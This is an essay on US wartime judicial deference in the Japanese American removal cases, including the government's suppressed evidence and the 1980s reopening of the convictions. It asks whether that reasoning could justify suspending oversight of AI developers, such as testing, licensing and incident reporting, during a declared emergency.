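# Wartime deference to the executive and the suspension of AI oversight in a declared emergency

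## What did the wartime courts defer to?

During the Second World War, Justice Hugo Black reportedly told his colleagues on the US Supreme Court why they should leave the army's treatment of Japanese Americans to the executive, led by President Franklin D. Roosevelt: "Somebody must run this war. It is either Roosevelt or us. And we cannot." Lawyers call this deference, meaning that a reviewer such as a court chooses to accept another body's judgment without deciding the matter afresh. Black's version, the wartime argument, is that courts should stand aside in an emergency because only the executive can run the response.

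A government that declared a security emergency over artificial intelligence could use the same argument to suspend outside checks on the companies that build AI. How much the wartime cases would support that argument depends on which claims judges accepted in the 1940s and who made those claims.

### Where the remark comes from

Writers usually credit the remark to the diaries of Justice Felix Frankfurter, who sat with Black for more than twenty years. They usually cite *America's Courts Can't Ignore the World* (2018), an essay in *The Atlantic* by Stephen Breyer, who was then a justice himself. At best, the remark is one judge's diary note of what another judge told him or the Court in private.

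Frankfurter's surviving papers cast doubt on the date of the remark. Accounts tend to attach it to *Korematsu v. United States*, which the Court heard in October 1944. But *Felix Frankfurter* (Nolen and Cartledge, 1997), the Library of Congress register of his papers, lists diaries for 1911, 1933 and 1943 and diary notes for 1945 to 1948, and nothing for 1944. History News Network's *The Great Paper Caper* recounts that a thief took more than a thousand pages from the collection, including letters between Frankfurter and Black and seven years of diaries. The known losses do not explain the gap, since the diaries on the library's list of missing items are from 1927 to 1931, 1937 and 1956. However, the historian Jill Lepore warns in *A Note about Sources* (2014) that the list is incomplete because the library never had a full inventory to check against. If Frankfurter wrote the words in a diary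 at the time, the year was more likely 1943, and the case was probably *Hirabayashi v. United States*, on the curfew. He may also have written them down from memory after the war.

Black left little to check this against. He thought justices' private papers were an unreliable guide to the Court's work, and in 1971, when he was dying, he told his children to burn his. According to Lepore, more than 600 binders of case notes were burned.

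A letter of 4 June 1943, written seventeen days before the curfew ruling, is better evidence of Black's outlook. In *Letter from Justice Felix Frankfurter to Chief Justice Harlan Stone*, Frankfurter (1943) described a two-hour talk in which Black said that as commanding general he would not let the removed men return even if the Court established their loyalty. This goes further than the famous remark, because a judge who doubts that courts can run a war might still expect the army to obey a court's finding. The famous remark is consistent with both the letter and Black's later majority opinion in *Korematsu*, but its exact wording and occasion rest on a single colleague's report.

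### The orders of 1942

On 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, where the army and navy were unprepared. The National Archives' *Executive Order 9066*, a chapter from a later federal commission's report, reports over 3,500 Americans dead or wounded and 149 aircraft lost. Two battleships were beyond saving and four more had sunk or run aground. On the mainland, officials took some 5,500 people into custody because they feared that leaders of Japanese American communities would help the enemy.

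Planning for a much larger removal began within weeks. On 11 February 1942 Roosevelt told the War Department to prepare a wholesale evacuation of the coast that would include American citizens, and asked it to be as reasonable as it could. The justification was military necessity, the claim that defence required the measure. But according to American Heritage's *When Laws Were Silent*, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his assistant secretary, John McCloy, obtained the president's authority before they had received the army's finding of necessity. That finding was in a recommendation by Lieutenant General John L. DeWitt, who commanded the defence of the West Coast.

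Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066 on 19 February. An executive order is a president's written directive to the executive branch. This one authorised the War Department to mark out military areas, exclude anyone it chose from them, and provide transport, food and shelter for the people it displaced. The text named no ancestry or nationality, and DeWitt specified those when he carried it out.

The order set no criminal penalty for civilians who disobeyed it. Stimson sent Congress a draft law to fill the gap, and Congress had passed it and Roosevelt had signed it by 21 March. The act made it a federal crime to break a commander's restrictions in a military area. DeWitt's command began issuing exclusion orders three days later, so Congress had attached criminal penalties to orders it had not yet seen.

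DeWitt also imposed a curfew from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. on enemy aliens and on American citizens of Japanese descent. The exclusion orders then required everyone of Japanese ancestry, citizen or not, to report to assembly points, from which officials moved them to camps inland. HistoryNet's *SCOTUS 101* puts the number removed at about 120,000, including about 80,000 citizens. Breyer put the number of citizens at more than 70,000 in a later judicial opinion quoted by History News Network.

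### What the Court upheld and what it left alone

Gordon Hirabayashi believed the curfew was unconstitutional and turned himself in to the FBI to challenge it. He was convicted and sentenced to three months, and his case reached the Supreme Court. In June 1943, Chief Justice Stone held that the curfew lay within the war power, the constitutional authority of Congress and the president to wage war. He reasoned that the two branches could consider facts relevant to defence even where those facts set citizens of one ancestry apart from the rest.

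All nine justices voted to uphold the curfew, some of them uneasily. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Court History* records that Justice William O. Douglas wrote separately that the Court was not considering the wisdom of the order, and that Justice Frank Murphy accepted such measures only in a "great emergency". Murphy had meant to dissent, but Frankfurter talked him out of it by arguing that a split would be disastrous in wartime, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Justice Frank Murphy and Racial Prejudice*.

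The justices upheld Hirabayashi's curfew conviction but did not rule on his other conviction, for failing to report for removal. They could avoid it because the two sentences ran at the same time. Douglas wanted the opinion to state that people in the camps might still seek release through habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner forces a jailer to justify the detention. In his June letter, Frankfurter pressed Stone to persuade Douglas not to insist on this. He argued that the draft already left those questions open by not deciding them, and that an explicit reservation would encourage lawsuits and raise hopes that the Court was unlikely to fulfil.

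The Supreme Court considered exclusion the following year. Fred Korematsu, a 23-year-old Californian welder, had stayed in San Leandro after an exclusion order covered it. A trial court convicted him, suspended his sentence and put him on five years' probation, but he was still sent to a camp. Nobody questioned his loyalty. The Court heard *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) on 11 and 12 October and upheld the exclusion order by six votes to three on 18 December.

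Black built his majority opinion on the curfew case. He conceded that losing one's home was a far greater deprivation than staying indoors at night, but found that both measures were closely related to preventing espionage and sabotage. HistoryNet reports that Justice Wiley Rutledge told the other justices in conference that he had known, when he accepted the curfew, that he would have to accept detention too. Douglas wrote a dissent but abandoned it and joined Black, a decision he claimed to regret for the rest of his life.

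Again the Court ruled on only part of the dispute. Korematsu argued that the exclusion and detention orders worked in tandem, since anyone the army excluded had to submit to confinement. The government asked the justices to consider only the charged offence, his defiance of the exclusion order. As *Korematsu, Hirabayashi, and the Second Monster*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, explains, the justices agreed and left detention to *Ex parte Endo*, which they decided the same day. *Korematsu* therefore approved the order that people leave their homes but avoided the question of their detention, though many people remember it as the case that approved the camps.

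### "Most rigid scrutiny" and the army's word

The opinion that upheld the exclusion also contains a principle that civil rights lawyers later used against racial segregation. Black wrote that legal restrictions on the rights of a single racial group are "immediately suspect" and that courts must subject them to "the most rigid scrutiny" (extract in Oxford University Press, 2013). He added that pressing public necessity might sometimes justify such restrictions, but racial antagonism never could.

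DeWitt's order passed that demanding test because the Court set the legal standard itself but took the facts from the army. Under Black's standard, only the gravest danger could justify forcing people out of their homes. The Court relied on the army to determine whether the West Coast faced such a danger in the spring of 1942. The standard also referred directly to the military's judgment. In the text on Famous Trials' *Korematsu v. United States*, only "apprehension by the proper military authorities" of grave and imminent danger could justify a curfew or an exclusion. Under that wording, the responsible officers' fear is enough, and a judge does not have to find that the danger was real.

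The Court used the same step to dismiss the objection that the army should have examined people one at a time. DeWitt insisted that he had no practical way to separate the loyal from the disloyal, and Black replied that the Court could not reject the military's finding. However strict its scrutiny was in principle, the Court had little left to examine once it accepted the military's own answer to the main factual question.

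Black gave his reasons at the end of the opinion, in a passage that History Matters reprints. He wrote that there was evidence of disloyalty on the part of some people, that the military authorities considered the need for action great, and that "time was short". The Court would not use hindsight to call the measures unjustified. More than two and a half years had passed by then, so the justices were not short of time as DeWitt had been, but they chose to judge the question as he had faced it.

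Black also relied on Congress, which he thought had no choice in wartime but to place its confidence in the military leaders. The dates suggest that the president and Congress endorsed the exclusion without testing DeWitt's judgment. Roosevelt had told the War Department to go ahead before DeWitt's recommendation arrived, and Congress had legislated before DeWitt issued an exclusion order. When the Court also declined to examine the basis for the finding, it was accepting one commander's judgment rather than the considered judgment of several institutions.

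In a more sympathetic account quoted by HistoryNet, Breyer suggests that the justices could find no way to protect individual liberty from the president without also taking away discretion he might need in a war. That difficulty is real even for judges who are neither credulous nor partisan. Some of the justices had been close to the war effort. Soon after Pearl Harbor, Lawfare recounts, Roosevelt had Justice James Byrnes help draft two statutes that widened presidential power, and he put Justice Owen Roberts in charge of the inquiry into the attack. But Byrnes left the Court before either ruling and Roberts dissented in *Korematsu*, so these ties explain less of the Court's deference than they might seem to.

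The decision has few defenders now. Roberts, Murphy and Justice Robert Jackson dissented, and it later emerged that the government had withheld evidence from the Court. The Court repudiated *Korematsu* in 2018, though *Supreme Court Errors That Persist*, a law review article, points out that it did not address *Hirabayashi*. *Courts and the Executive in Wartime*, a study in the *California Law Review*, treats the record as a reason to question whether courts should defer so extensively on national security in general.

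### Deference, delegation and exemption

Deference is something a reviewing court does, though people arguing about emergency power often confuse it with acts that other bodies perform. In *Korematsu*, the Court had the power to strike down the exclusion order but chose not to test the military's finding behind it. That choice left the power of review intact, so judges in a later case can test a similar finding more closely.

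A legislature delegates when it gives part of its own power to someone else. The act of March 1942 did this: it let military commanders write rules for civilians and made violations punishable. The wording of the statute determines the extent of the delegated power, and the legislature can narrow or repeal the statute.

An exemption temporarily frees certain people or acts from a rule that remains in force. Suppose a law requires AI developers to report a serious failure to an authority within three days, and an official excuses companies that are helping to repel a cyberattack from this duty for ninety days. Every other developer must still obey the law. DeWitt's orders in the curfew and exclusion cases placed new burdens on people and exempted nobody from an existing duty.

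An emergency suspension of AI rules could involve all of these at once. A legislature might delegate the power to suspend, an official might use it to exempt developers, and a court might then defer to the official's finding that the emergency required it. Black's reasoning bears directly only on the court's part, because it gives judges a ground for not interfering with a power the executive already holds. A court's reluctance to run a war does not give an official a power that the statute omits.

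The exemption would also change who has a reason to complain. Hirabayashi and Korematsu could challenge the army's orders in court because each had been convicted of violating them. A company that no longer has to report its failures has no reason to sue, and the people those failures might harm may never learn that the duty has lapsed.

AI oversight means outside checks on AI developers: testing or review before release, licensing, audits, and incident reporting, which is a duty to tell an authority about serious failures or near misses within a set time. A declared emergency is a formal finding by a government that gives it extra powers. If a government declared an emergency over AI, could the Court's reasoning for accepting DeWitt's word also justify suspending these checks until the danger had passed?

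## Why should anyone defer in an emergency?

Black's reported remark gives one reason for deference, which is that judges cannot run a war. The full wartime argument needs five premises:

1. Speed: the danger calls for decisions faster than a reviewer can make them.
2. Information: the executive knows things about the danger that the reviewer does not, and cannot safely share them.
3. Competence: the executive has the training and experience to judge what the danger requires.
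4. Error cost: wrongly restraining the executive costs more than wrongly permitting it to act.
5. Temporariness: the measure will end with the emergency, and others can correct any mistakes afterwards.

The conclusion is that a reviewer should stand aside until the emergency ends.

Black touched on all five in his *Korematsu* opinion. He cited the shortness of time and relied on the army's judgment. In the extracts published as *Dissent in Korematsu v. United States* (Jackson and Black, 1944), he also held that the power to protect must match the danger and described the exclusion as temporary.

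Urgency may excuse the executive for acting before a review, but it is no reason to skip the review once there is time for one. If the executive can share its information, perhaps in a closed hearing, the reviewer does not have to take its word. Even with the facts, the executive may lack the competence to judge them. For example, a general who knows how to defend a harbour may not know how to judge the loyalty of the people who live beside it.

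The premise that wrongly blocking a measure does more harm than wrongly allowing it matters most when the evidence is weak. Let p be the chance that a measure is necessary, R the harm from wrongly blocking it and W the harm from wrongly allowing it. A reviewer who wants the least expected harm should allow the measure when p × R is greater than (1 − p) × W, which means p is greater than W / (R + W). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the measure has to be more likely necessary than not. If wrongly blocking it is ten times as harmful, any chance above one in eleven is enough. A reviewer who accepts the executive's account of the stakes may therefore approve measures that are probably unnecessary. If the premise is false, the reviewer should ask for good evidence before allowing the measure.

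W stays low when a measure is temporary. When a measure outlasts the emergency or does irreversible harm, W rises, and a reviewer should want more evidence. The army had finished the removal about two years before the Court ruled on Korematsu's case. By then, many families had gone through what American Heritage describes as forced sales of houses and businesses, which no ruling on the exclusion order could undo.

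The argument also assumes that the emergency is real. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, notes that the United States had been in one state of emergency or another for forty years, and warns that presidents now find it easy and tempting to invent a crisis to gain emergency powers. A reviewer could accept every premise about how to respond to a danger and still insist on deciding whether the danger exists.

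### The modern case for deference

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule built a general theory from these premises. Their 2003 article *Accommodating Emergencies* contrasts two views of what judges should do. Under "strict enforcement", judges apply the same rules in war and peace, although the government wins more often in war because it has stronger reasons to act. Under "accommodation", which Posner and Vermeule prefer, judges relax the rules. They might first ask whether there is an emergency and, if so, allow any action that has a rational basis.

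Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *Terror in the Balance*, argued that judges should neither second-guess security policy nor block it on constitutional grounds. They pictured liberty and security as lying on a frontier, where a society can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other. In an emergency, security becomes more valuable, so the best point on the frontier moves toward it. This assumes that governments are already on the frontier. If a government is restricting liberty in ways that add no security, it can restore that liberty without losing security, and a reviewer who finds such waste makes everyone better off. The lawyer Aziz Huq notes in *Foolish Deference*, his critical review of the book for the Brennan Center, that Posner and Vermeule doubt much of this waste remains.

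Their case against judges is comparative. As Huq summarises it, executives make no more mistakes in a crisis than at other times, whereas courts become more likely to strike the wrong balance. The argument therefore works even if the executive handles emergencies badly, as long as judges get worse at correcting it. Huq doubts that a model of rational actors can describe how real governments behave, and the wartime record gives some support to that doubt. One reviewer of *Terror in the Balance* was willing to accept that officials mean well but still wanted judges to check that each action was reasonable.

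In *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, Posner (2013) expects judges to add little in an emergency because the executive is a hierarchy that can act decisively and has people trained in security. Judges can ask for secret intelligence, but the government will refuse because it fears leaks. Posner thinks the danger of abuse is exaggerated, since presidents want to win elections and cannot hide whether terrorists are killing civilians. He treats deference as a presumption that weakens as governments learn. A second attack by al-Qaeda, he wrote, would justify less deference than the first because officials knew more about the group.

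The political theorist Stephen Holmes attacked the speed premise in *In Case of Emergency* (Holmes, 2009) with a story about his daughter, who was in a coma after a fall. Two nurses hurried in to give her a transfusion. One read out the blood type on the bag and the other read it from her chart, and then they swapped and did it again. The check takes time that a patient may not have, but hospitals keep it because staff under pressure make basic errors, such as giving the wrong blood. Holmes argued that governments in a crisis also do better when they follow rules.

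Posner replied that protocols come from experience with recurring events, and nobody had experience of anything like September 11. Officials had to write new rules while the threat continued, and mostly in secret, because terrorists, unlike patients, have reason to exploit a published procedure. He agreed that rules suit junior officials who face the same situation repeatedly. He and Holmes therefore disagree less than they seem to, and mainly about how far a new emergency resembles old ones. Holmes's example also means that anyone who invokes speed should be able to say how long a check takes and which mistakes it catches.

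None of these writers was discussing AI regulators, so applying their arguments to one is an inference. Posner's thesis covers "other government institutions" as well as courts, and he holds that officials inside the executive should follow the president's orders. Posner and Vermeule also extended their argument to the 2008 financial crisis, when they thought legislators and judges had "no real choice" but to hand over power. On this view, an AI agency inside the executive should suspend testing or licensing when the president tells it to, and an independent agency should presume that the president has good reasons.

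However, Posner compares the executive with judges, and a regulator differs from a court in the ways that matter most to him. A regulator could employ engineers, keep secrets and decide within days. It would still not be expert in enemy intentions, but it would be closer than a court to the executive in speed, information and competence. Posner's distinction between rules and discretion also applies to some checks more than others. Incident reporting is a recurring task for junior staff, much like the nurses' check, so his argument gives little support for suspending it. His argument gives more support for waiving a fixed testing schedule when a new kind of attack requires a model that has not finished its tests.

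### Rehnquist's more guarded version

William Rehnquist, chief justice from 1986 to 2005, defended much of the wartime Court's caution in *All the Laws but One* (1998) and in an American Heritage essay on the same cases. Eugene Rostow, a Yale law professor, had proposed that judges hold a full inquiry into military necessity. Rehnquist thought this "extraordinarily dubious" because courts exclude much evidence, focus on individual disputes and take a long time, so they are poorly suited to deciding urgent questions about defence.

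Yet Rehnquist also believed that the army's claims were "undoubtedly exaggerated", and he explained why a commander would exaggerate. Ten days after Pearl Harbor, the government dismissed the army and navy commanders in Hawaii for failing to anticipate the attack. DeWitt could see what happened to officers who prepared too little, and protecting civil liberty was not part of his job. Rehnquist expected better of Stimson and McCloy, who were civilians and far from the coast, but they too seemed to feel that protecting it was not their responsibility.

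This is a serious problem for the error-cost premise. An official who would lose his post for doing too little but face no penalty for doing too much will tend to overstate the danger of restraint, even if he is honest and skilled. Somebody else has to weigh the harm of doing too much, and in 1942 nobody with power did. Attorney General Francis Biddle, who had opposed the removal of Japanese Americans, later wrote that wartime presidents left constitutional questions to the Supreme Court. The Court accepted the army's judgment when the removal was challenged.

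Rehnquist neither expected nor wanted civil liberty to be as favoured in wartime as in peacetime. But he hoped judges would look more carefully at the basis for a government's claim of necessity, so that the laws would still speak in wartime, though "with a somewhat different voice". By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could accept looser rules in an emergency and still ask to see the grounds for them. The regulator might be the only body responsible for assessing the harm an AI accident would do, since the officials who declared the emergency would answer to the public mainly for the attack.

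### Refusing to approve what you cannot stop

Rehnquist took some of his doubts about judges from Robert Jackson, who had dissented in *Korematsu*. Even in dissent, Jackson conceded that commanders act on information that courts often could not admit and on assumptions that nobody could prove. He wrote that their measures must first be successful, rather than legal, and that a commander may be unreasonably cautious and "perhaps he should be." Jackson said the evidence before him did not show whether DeWitt's orders were reasonable precautions.

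Jackson rejected the conclusion anyway, because he distinguished between stopping the army and approving what it did. In effect, he accepted that the order was temporary but denied that the court's approval would be. A military order seldom outlives the emergency, and the next commander may revoke it, but a ruling that the Constitution permits the order remains after the war. The principle then "lies about like a loaded weapon", ready for any authority with a plausible claim of urgent need. Jackson would have reversed Korematsu's conviction and set him free without interfering with the army.

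The weakness of this position is that the army could still have removed Korematsu's neighbours by force, even though under Jackson's rule no court would have punished him for staying in San Leandro. Jackson's views also shifted over his career. Fisher, in *Sources and Limits for Presidential Power*, finds that he moved between promoting judicial independence and deferring to executive and military officials, especially in wartime.

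Jackson's prediction has also had a mixed record. Issacharoff and Pildes (2004), in *Between Civil Libertarianism and Executive Unilateralism*, wrote that they knew of no case in which anyone had cited *Korematsu* to support a government action. They said judges had used it as an example of what to avoid, and that it had encouraged closer review. That may be because the decision became so notorious. A less famous ruling could do the harm Jackson feared without meeting the same resistance.

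A regulator following Jackson would withhold its approval even from an act it could not prevent. Suppose a president orders an untested model into use against a cyberattack and the testing body has no power to stop it. The testers would record that they had not tested the model, and would refuse to issue either a pass or a formal waiver. No developer could then cite a waiver from this emergency in the next one. The refusal might also have some effect during the present emergency, because it would deny the president a certificate to publicise. Posner observes that presidents are tempted to publicise their lawyers' opinions only when those are favourable, and they could use a regulator's certificate in the same way.

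The law professor David Cole was more hopeful about the fact that precedents last. In *Judging the Next Emergency* (2003), he conceded that courts have often failed to protect people during a crisis. But cases take years, so judges frequently rule after the fear has subsided, and they have to give reasons that later officials must take into account. On this account, judicial review helps most in the next emergency, and the courts' slowness, which counts against them under the speed premise, is part of their value.

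The drawback is that a good ruling may come too late to help the people whom the measure harms first. Applied to AI, Cole's reasoning suggests that a regulator might postpone its examination but should not abandon it. If it let developers skip a safety test during an attack, it could still examine that decision six months later and publish a reasoned finding on whether the waiver had been necessary.

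### Breaking the law openly

Oren Gross, another law professor, would leave the law unchanged in an emergency and let officials break it. In *Chaos and Rules* (Gross 2003), he thought it naive or hypocritical to insist that ordinary rules hold in a disaster, because governments will do whatever they think necessary. But he also opposed bending the rules, since flexible rules are easy to manipulate and exceptions tend to spread into ordinary law. Bruce Ackerman, whom Gross cites, has instead proposed writing limited emergency powers into law in advance.

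Under Gross's procedure, an official who believes that a catastrophe requires breaking the law does so and openly admits it. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify the act. Gross gives the example of police who hold a suspect they are certain has planted a bomb in a crowded shopping mall. He would keep an absolute legal ban on torture even though he expects the police to torture the suspect. Afterwards they might face prosecution, civil suits or the loss of their jobs, or the legislature might pass a law that protects them. Gross relies on their uncertainty about the outcome to restrain them.

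Gross's model restrains officials only if the public might refuse to forgive them for breaking the law. Rehnquist found that no significant part of public opinion opposed the removal of Japanese Americans in 1942, so DeWitt could probably have admitted to breaking the law and still expected forgiveness. The model protects people least when the majority is frightened and the harm falls on an unpopular minority.

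Gross's approach also depends on candour, which creates a particular difficulty for AI oversight. A regulator would grant no waiver, and an official who had to ignore a testing rule during an attack would report it and ask the legislature for forgiveness afterwards. This could work for a licence or a test, because others can see that it was skipped. It could not work for incident reporting if the official also concealed the missing reports, because the public would not know there was anything to ratify or condemn. Gross was also writing about public officials. A private developer that broke a rule would not answer to voters, so a legislature would have to decide whether the company could ask for forgiveness at all.

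### Asking whether the legislature agreed

Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes argued that American courts have mostly asked whether Congress and the president both endorsed a measure, a question judges can answer without deciding how dangerous an enemy is. Judges have usually accepted measures that both endorsed, but have been much more willing to intervene when the president acted alone or went beyond what Congress allowed.

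In *Hirabayashi*, Stone relied on the fact that Congress had authorised the curfew and declined to say whether the president could have imposed it alone. The Court had taken the same approach in *Ex parte Quirin* (1942), when it allowed a military commission to try German saboteurs who had landed on Long Island. The government claimed that the president could create such commissions alone, but the justices did not decide that question because Congress had already approved trials of this kind.

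This approach is attractive because it makes sense even if the premises about speed, information and competence are all true. A judge does not need secret intelligence to read a statute. The president and members of Congress also answer to different voters, so their agreement should be harder to obtain than a single official's decision. Posner and Vermeule, in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, nevertheless doubt that judges should be more sceptical of a president who acts alone than of one who acts under a statute.

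*Korematsu* is a greater difficulty. Issacharoff and Pildes call it "a powerful counterexample" to the idea that agreement between the two branches is enough to prevent excessive measures. Congress and the president both supported the exclusion, but it was still unjustifiable. Congress had legislated before it saw DeWitt's orders, so its consent was weak evidence that they were necessary. Issacharoff and Pildes accept that a legislature's endorsement may be "more apparent than real", but they think judges do some good by continuing to require it.

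A regulator ordered to stand aside could ask for the legal authority behind the order. If a statute let an official suspend licensing but did not mention incident reporting, the regulator would stop issuing licences and keep collecting reports. It could do this without taking a view on the emergency itself. The experience of 1942 suggests a stricter test, in which the regulator also asks whether legislators knew what they were suspending when they voted.

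How much this would achieve depends on the country. Issacharoff and Pildes question whether the American approach suits parliamentary systems, where the government normally has a majority in the legislature. A regulator in such a country could learn little from the legislature's approval of the suspension except that the government wanted it.

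## Was the army's evidence true?

Judges who defer to an official depend on that official's account of the facts, and in the wartime cases the Supreme Court had very little other evidence. Government lawyers admitted in their *Hirabayashi* brief that the trial record held no comprehensive account of the facts behind the curfew and the exclusion. Instead, they asked the justices to take judicial notice of the danger, which means accepting a fact without proof because it is common knowledge or appears in reliable official documents.

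Papers that researchers later found in government archives contradict much of the evidence the lawyers offered. They also identify officials who knew at the time that it was untrue, including some who worked on the government's briefs.

### The navy's expert on loyalty

The government's case depended on the claim that nobody could quickly separate loyal Japanese Americans from disloyal ones. Lieutenant Commander Kenneth Ringle, an expert on Japanese intelligence at the Office of Naval Intelligence, had concluded the opposite by 26 January 1942, more than three weeks before Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066. In *Hirabayashi v. US*, Judge Mary Schroeder (1987) summarised his findings that the culture of Japanese Americans had not made them a high risk and that officials could examine people individually without much delay. The army went on to remove more than thirty times as many people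 as naval intelligence considered potentially disloyal. The law professor Jerry Kang reports in *Denying Prejudice* that naval intelligence put that number at fewer than 3,500, most of them already in custody.

Edward Ennis ran the Justice Department's Alien Enemy Control Unit and helped write the *Hirabayashi* brief. On 30 April 1943 he wrote about Ringle's work to Charles Fahy, the Solicitor General, who argued the government's cases before the Supreme Court. Ennis thought the department might have a duty to tell the justices about it, and warned that any other course "might approximate the suppression of evidence". The government did not mention Ringle's analysis in the brief, where it argued that the disloyal "could not readily be singled out".

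### The rewritten report

DeWitt gave no factual explanation for his orders when he issued them in 1942. He wrote one afterwards, the *Final Report*, and sent it to Washington on 15 April 1943, while the Justice Department was preparing to argue that there had been no time for individual hearings. DeWitt wrote instead that traits peculiar to people of Japanese ancestry made it impossible ever to tell the loyal from the disloyal, and that the difficulty was not "insufficient time in which to make such a determination".

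The report alarmed the War Department. Assistant Secretary McCloy and Colonel Karl Bendetsen, who ran the removal programme, pressed DeWitt to change it. He resisted at first, although he wrote that he did not want to compromise the government's case in the Supreme Court. He eventually gave in. The department proposed about fifty-five changes. The revisers cut the passage about time and added that the residents' loyalties were unknown and that "time was of the essence". They also cut DeWitt's statement that the need for exclusion would last as long as the war, which would have been hard to reconcile with any claim that the measure was temporary.

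The new version is dated 5 June 1943. The War Department then tried to destroy every copy of the old one. In a memo of 29 June, eight days after the Court upheld the curfew, a member of DeWitt's staff certified that he had watched the drafts and proofs burn.

DeWitt's original wording removes urgency from the army's case. If no amount of time would have allowed anyone to judge loyalty, the exclusion would have been just as justified after a year of hearings, and urgency gave judges no reason to defer. The case then rested only on DeWitt's belief that the loyalty of people of Japanese ancestry could not be known.

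Judge Voorhees, who reheard Hirabayashi's case in the 1980s, also concluded that the justices would not have had to defer if they had known DeWitt's reason, because separating the loyal from the disloyal required judicial judgment. He added that Hirabayashi's lawyers could have pointed to tens of thousands of infants, schoolchildren, housewives and elderly people whom officials could have cleared with very little effort.

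Officials added the claim of urgency to the report more than a year after the orders, when they needed it for a case in progress. Other emergencies may leave no time for review, but a reviewer who is told this should ask to see what officials wrote when they acted.

### Radio signals and a footnote

The War Department published the revised report in January 1944. In it, DeWitt alleged that Japanese Americans had used illegal radio transmitters and signalled enemy ships from the shore. He said the Justice Department's refusal to allow mass searches had forced him to remove the whole population.

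J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, replied in a February 1944 memo that the bureau had no information of any such signalling. The Federal Communications Commission, which monitored the airwaves, had investigated many reports from the army and navy early in the war. Its chairman, James Fly, wrote in April 1944 that "in no case was the transmission other than legitimate". According to Kang, the commission also chided the army for concluding that broadcasts from Japan had come from California. John Burling, a Justice Department lawyer who worked with Ennis, called DeWitt's statements "intentional falsehoods", because the commission had reported its findings to DeWitt in detail.

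Burling wanted to warn the Supreme Court in a footnote to the *Korematsu* brief. Judge Marilyn Patel, who heard Korematsu's case in the 1980s, printed the successive versions in her opinion:

- Burling's draft described DeWitt's account as "in conflict with information in the possession of the Department of Justice". It asked the Court not to take judicial notice of those parts of the report.
- Fahy's revision kept that request but changed the conflict to one with "the views of this Department".
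- The printed footnote mentioned no conflict. It said that the government relied on the report for statistics and other details, and otherwise only where it related to facts set out in the brief.

A justice who read that the department had contrary information could have asked to see it. The word "views" in the printed version suggested a disagreement between two offices, and gave the Court no reason to think that the FBI had contradicted the general. Burling objected to Fahy's change, and on 30 September 1944 Ennis argued that the department had an ethical duty not to cite a source it knew to be untrue. He warned that if the department stayed silent, the history of the removal would be "as the military choose to state it". Both men eventually signed the brief.

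### The invasion the army did not expect

In 1943 the government told the Court that the main danger on the coast had been a Japanese invasion, which disloyal residents might help. Stone accepted this in his opinion, and Douglas called the threat "not fanciful but real".

Army intelligence's secret reports from December 1941 to the spring of 1942 never mentioned an invasion of the West Coast, the legal historian Eric Muller found in *Hirabayashi and the Invasion Evasion* (2010). They listed submarine activity and possible air raids. Distance helps to explain why. Yokohama is more than 4,500 miles from San Francisco, a voyage of at least eighteen days at ten knots. When DeWitt asked for thousands more troops, Lieutenant General Lesley McNair advised against it, because forces on that scale would be "defending against very little or nothing". George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, agreed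 with McNair and refused the request.

In January 1942 Marshall sent Brigadier General Mark Clark to inspect the coast. Clark recommended ending its status as a theatre of operations, the army's term for an area organised for combat. Provost Marshal General Allen Gullion, who was pressing for the removal of Japanese Americans, objected. He wrote that the change would weaken "military necessity" as a basis for the removal and help the attorney general argue against it before the president. He did not claim that Clark had underestimated the Japanese.

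On 3 February 1942, Clark and Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, shared the generals' assessment with a group of senators and representatives, telling them that an invasion was "out of the question". By October a graduate student, Morton Grodzins, was discussing Stark's testimony with Ennis, who already knew how the legislators had reacted to it. Seven months later Ennis signed the brief that presented invasion as the principal danger.

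Muller finds this hard to explain, since Ennis had opposed the removal and fought over other falsehoods. Ennis may have thought second-hand reports were too weak a basis for challenging the army, though he had raised Ringle's views on similarly informal evidence. Muller also speculates that decades of popular stories about an Asian invasion made the threat seem real to Ennis even after he had heard it was not.

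The coast faced some danger. A submarine shelled an oil refinery near Santa Barbara on 23 February 1942, and army intelligence then briefly rated surprise air attacks as likely. But the government devoted only one sentence of its brief to bombing raids. It argued for treating a whole population as a risk because a few residents could help a landing force, and the army's planners expected no landing.

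### What Murphy saw without the archives

Justice Murphy had none of these papers when he dissented in *Korematsu* in December 1944, so he relied on the published report, the briefs and the dates of events. He wrote that "leisure and deliberation seem to have been more of the essence than speed", noting that nearly four months had passed between Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order, and almost eleven before the army removed the last of the people it called dangerous.

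Murphy was answering the phrase the War Department had inserted. He objected that the army had merely asserted that loyalties "were unknown and time was of the essence", and had given no adequate reason for denying Japanese Americans the individual hearings it gave people of German and Italian descent. He also cited British practice. The American Civil Liberties Union had told the Court in 1943 that 112 British tribunals heard the cases of 74,220 enemy aliens in six months and interned only about 2,000 people. At that rate, hearings for all 120,000 people the army removed, including children, would have taken less than ten months.

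Murphy quoted a *Saturday Evening Post* article as evidence of other motives. In it, white farming interests admitted that they wanted their Japanese competitors gone for selfish reasons. He called the majority's decision a "legalization of racism".

His dissent matters to the argument about deference because he had no secret intelligence or military training. He could not know that the army expected no invasion or that DeWitt had first given another reason, but he saw that the stated reason did not fit the dates and declined to accept it on the army's word.

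### Reopening the convictions

In 1982 Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher for a federal commission on the wartime removal, found the only surviving copy of DeWitt's original report in the National Archives. She and the historian Peter Irons also uncovered the intelligence memos and the drafts of the footnote. In 1983 Korematsu and Hirabayashi asked the courts to overturn their convictions, as did Minoru Yasui, who had broken the curfew in Oregon.

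They used a writ of error coram nobis, an old procedure that lets a court correct a fundamental error of fact in a criminal conviction after the sentence is over. Habeas corpus was unavailable to them because it helps only people in custody.

The government did not defend Korematsu's conviction, but it asked Patel to set the conviction aside without examining what officials had done in the 1940s. She refused to skip that inquiry, and held in 1984 that the government had "knowingly withheld information from the courts" and had left the justices with a selective record. She thought nobody could say whether a fuller record would have changed the result, but that the petition did not depend on this because a court relies on the government for facts that only the government has. Her ruling corrected the facts only in Korematsu's case and left the Supreme Court's legal decision in place.

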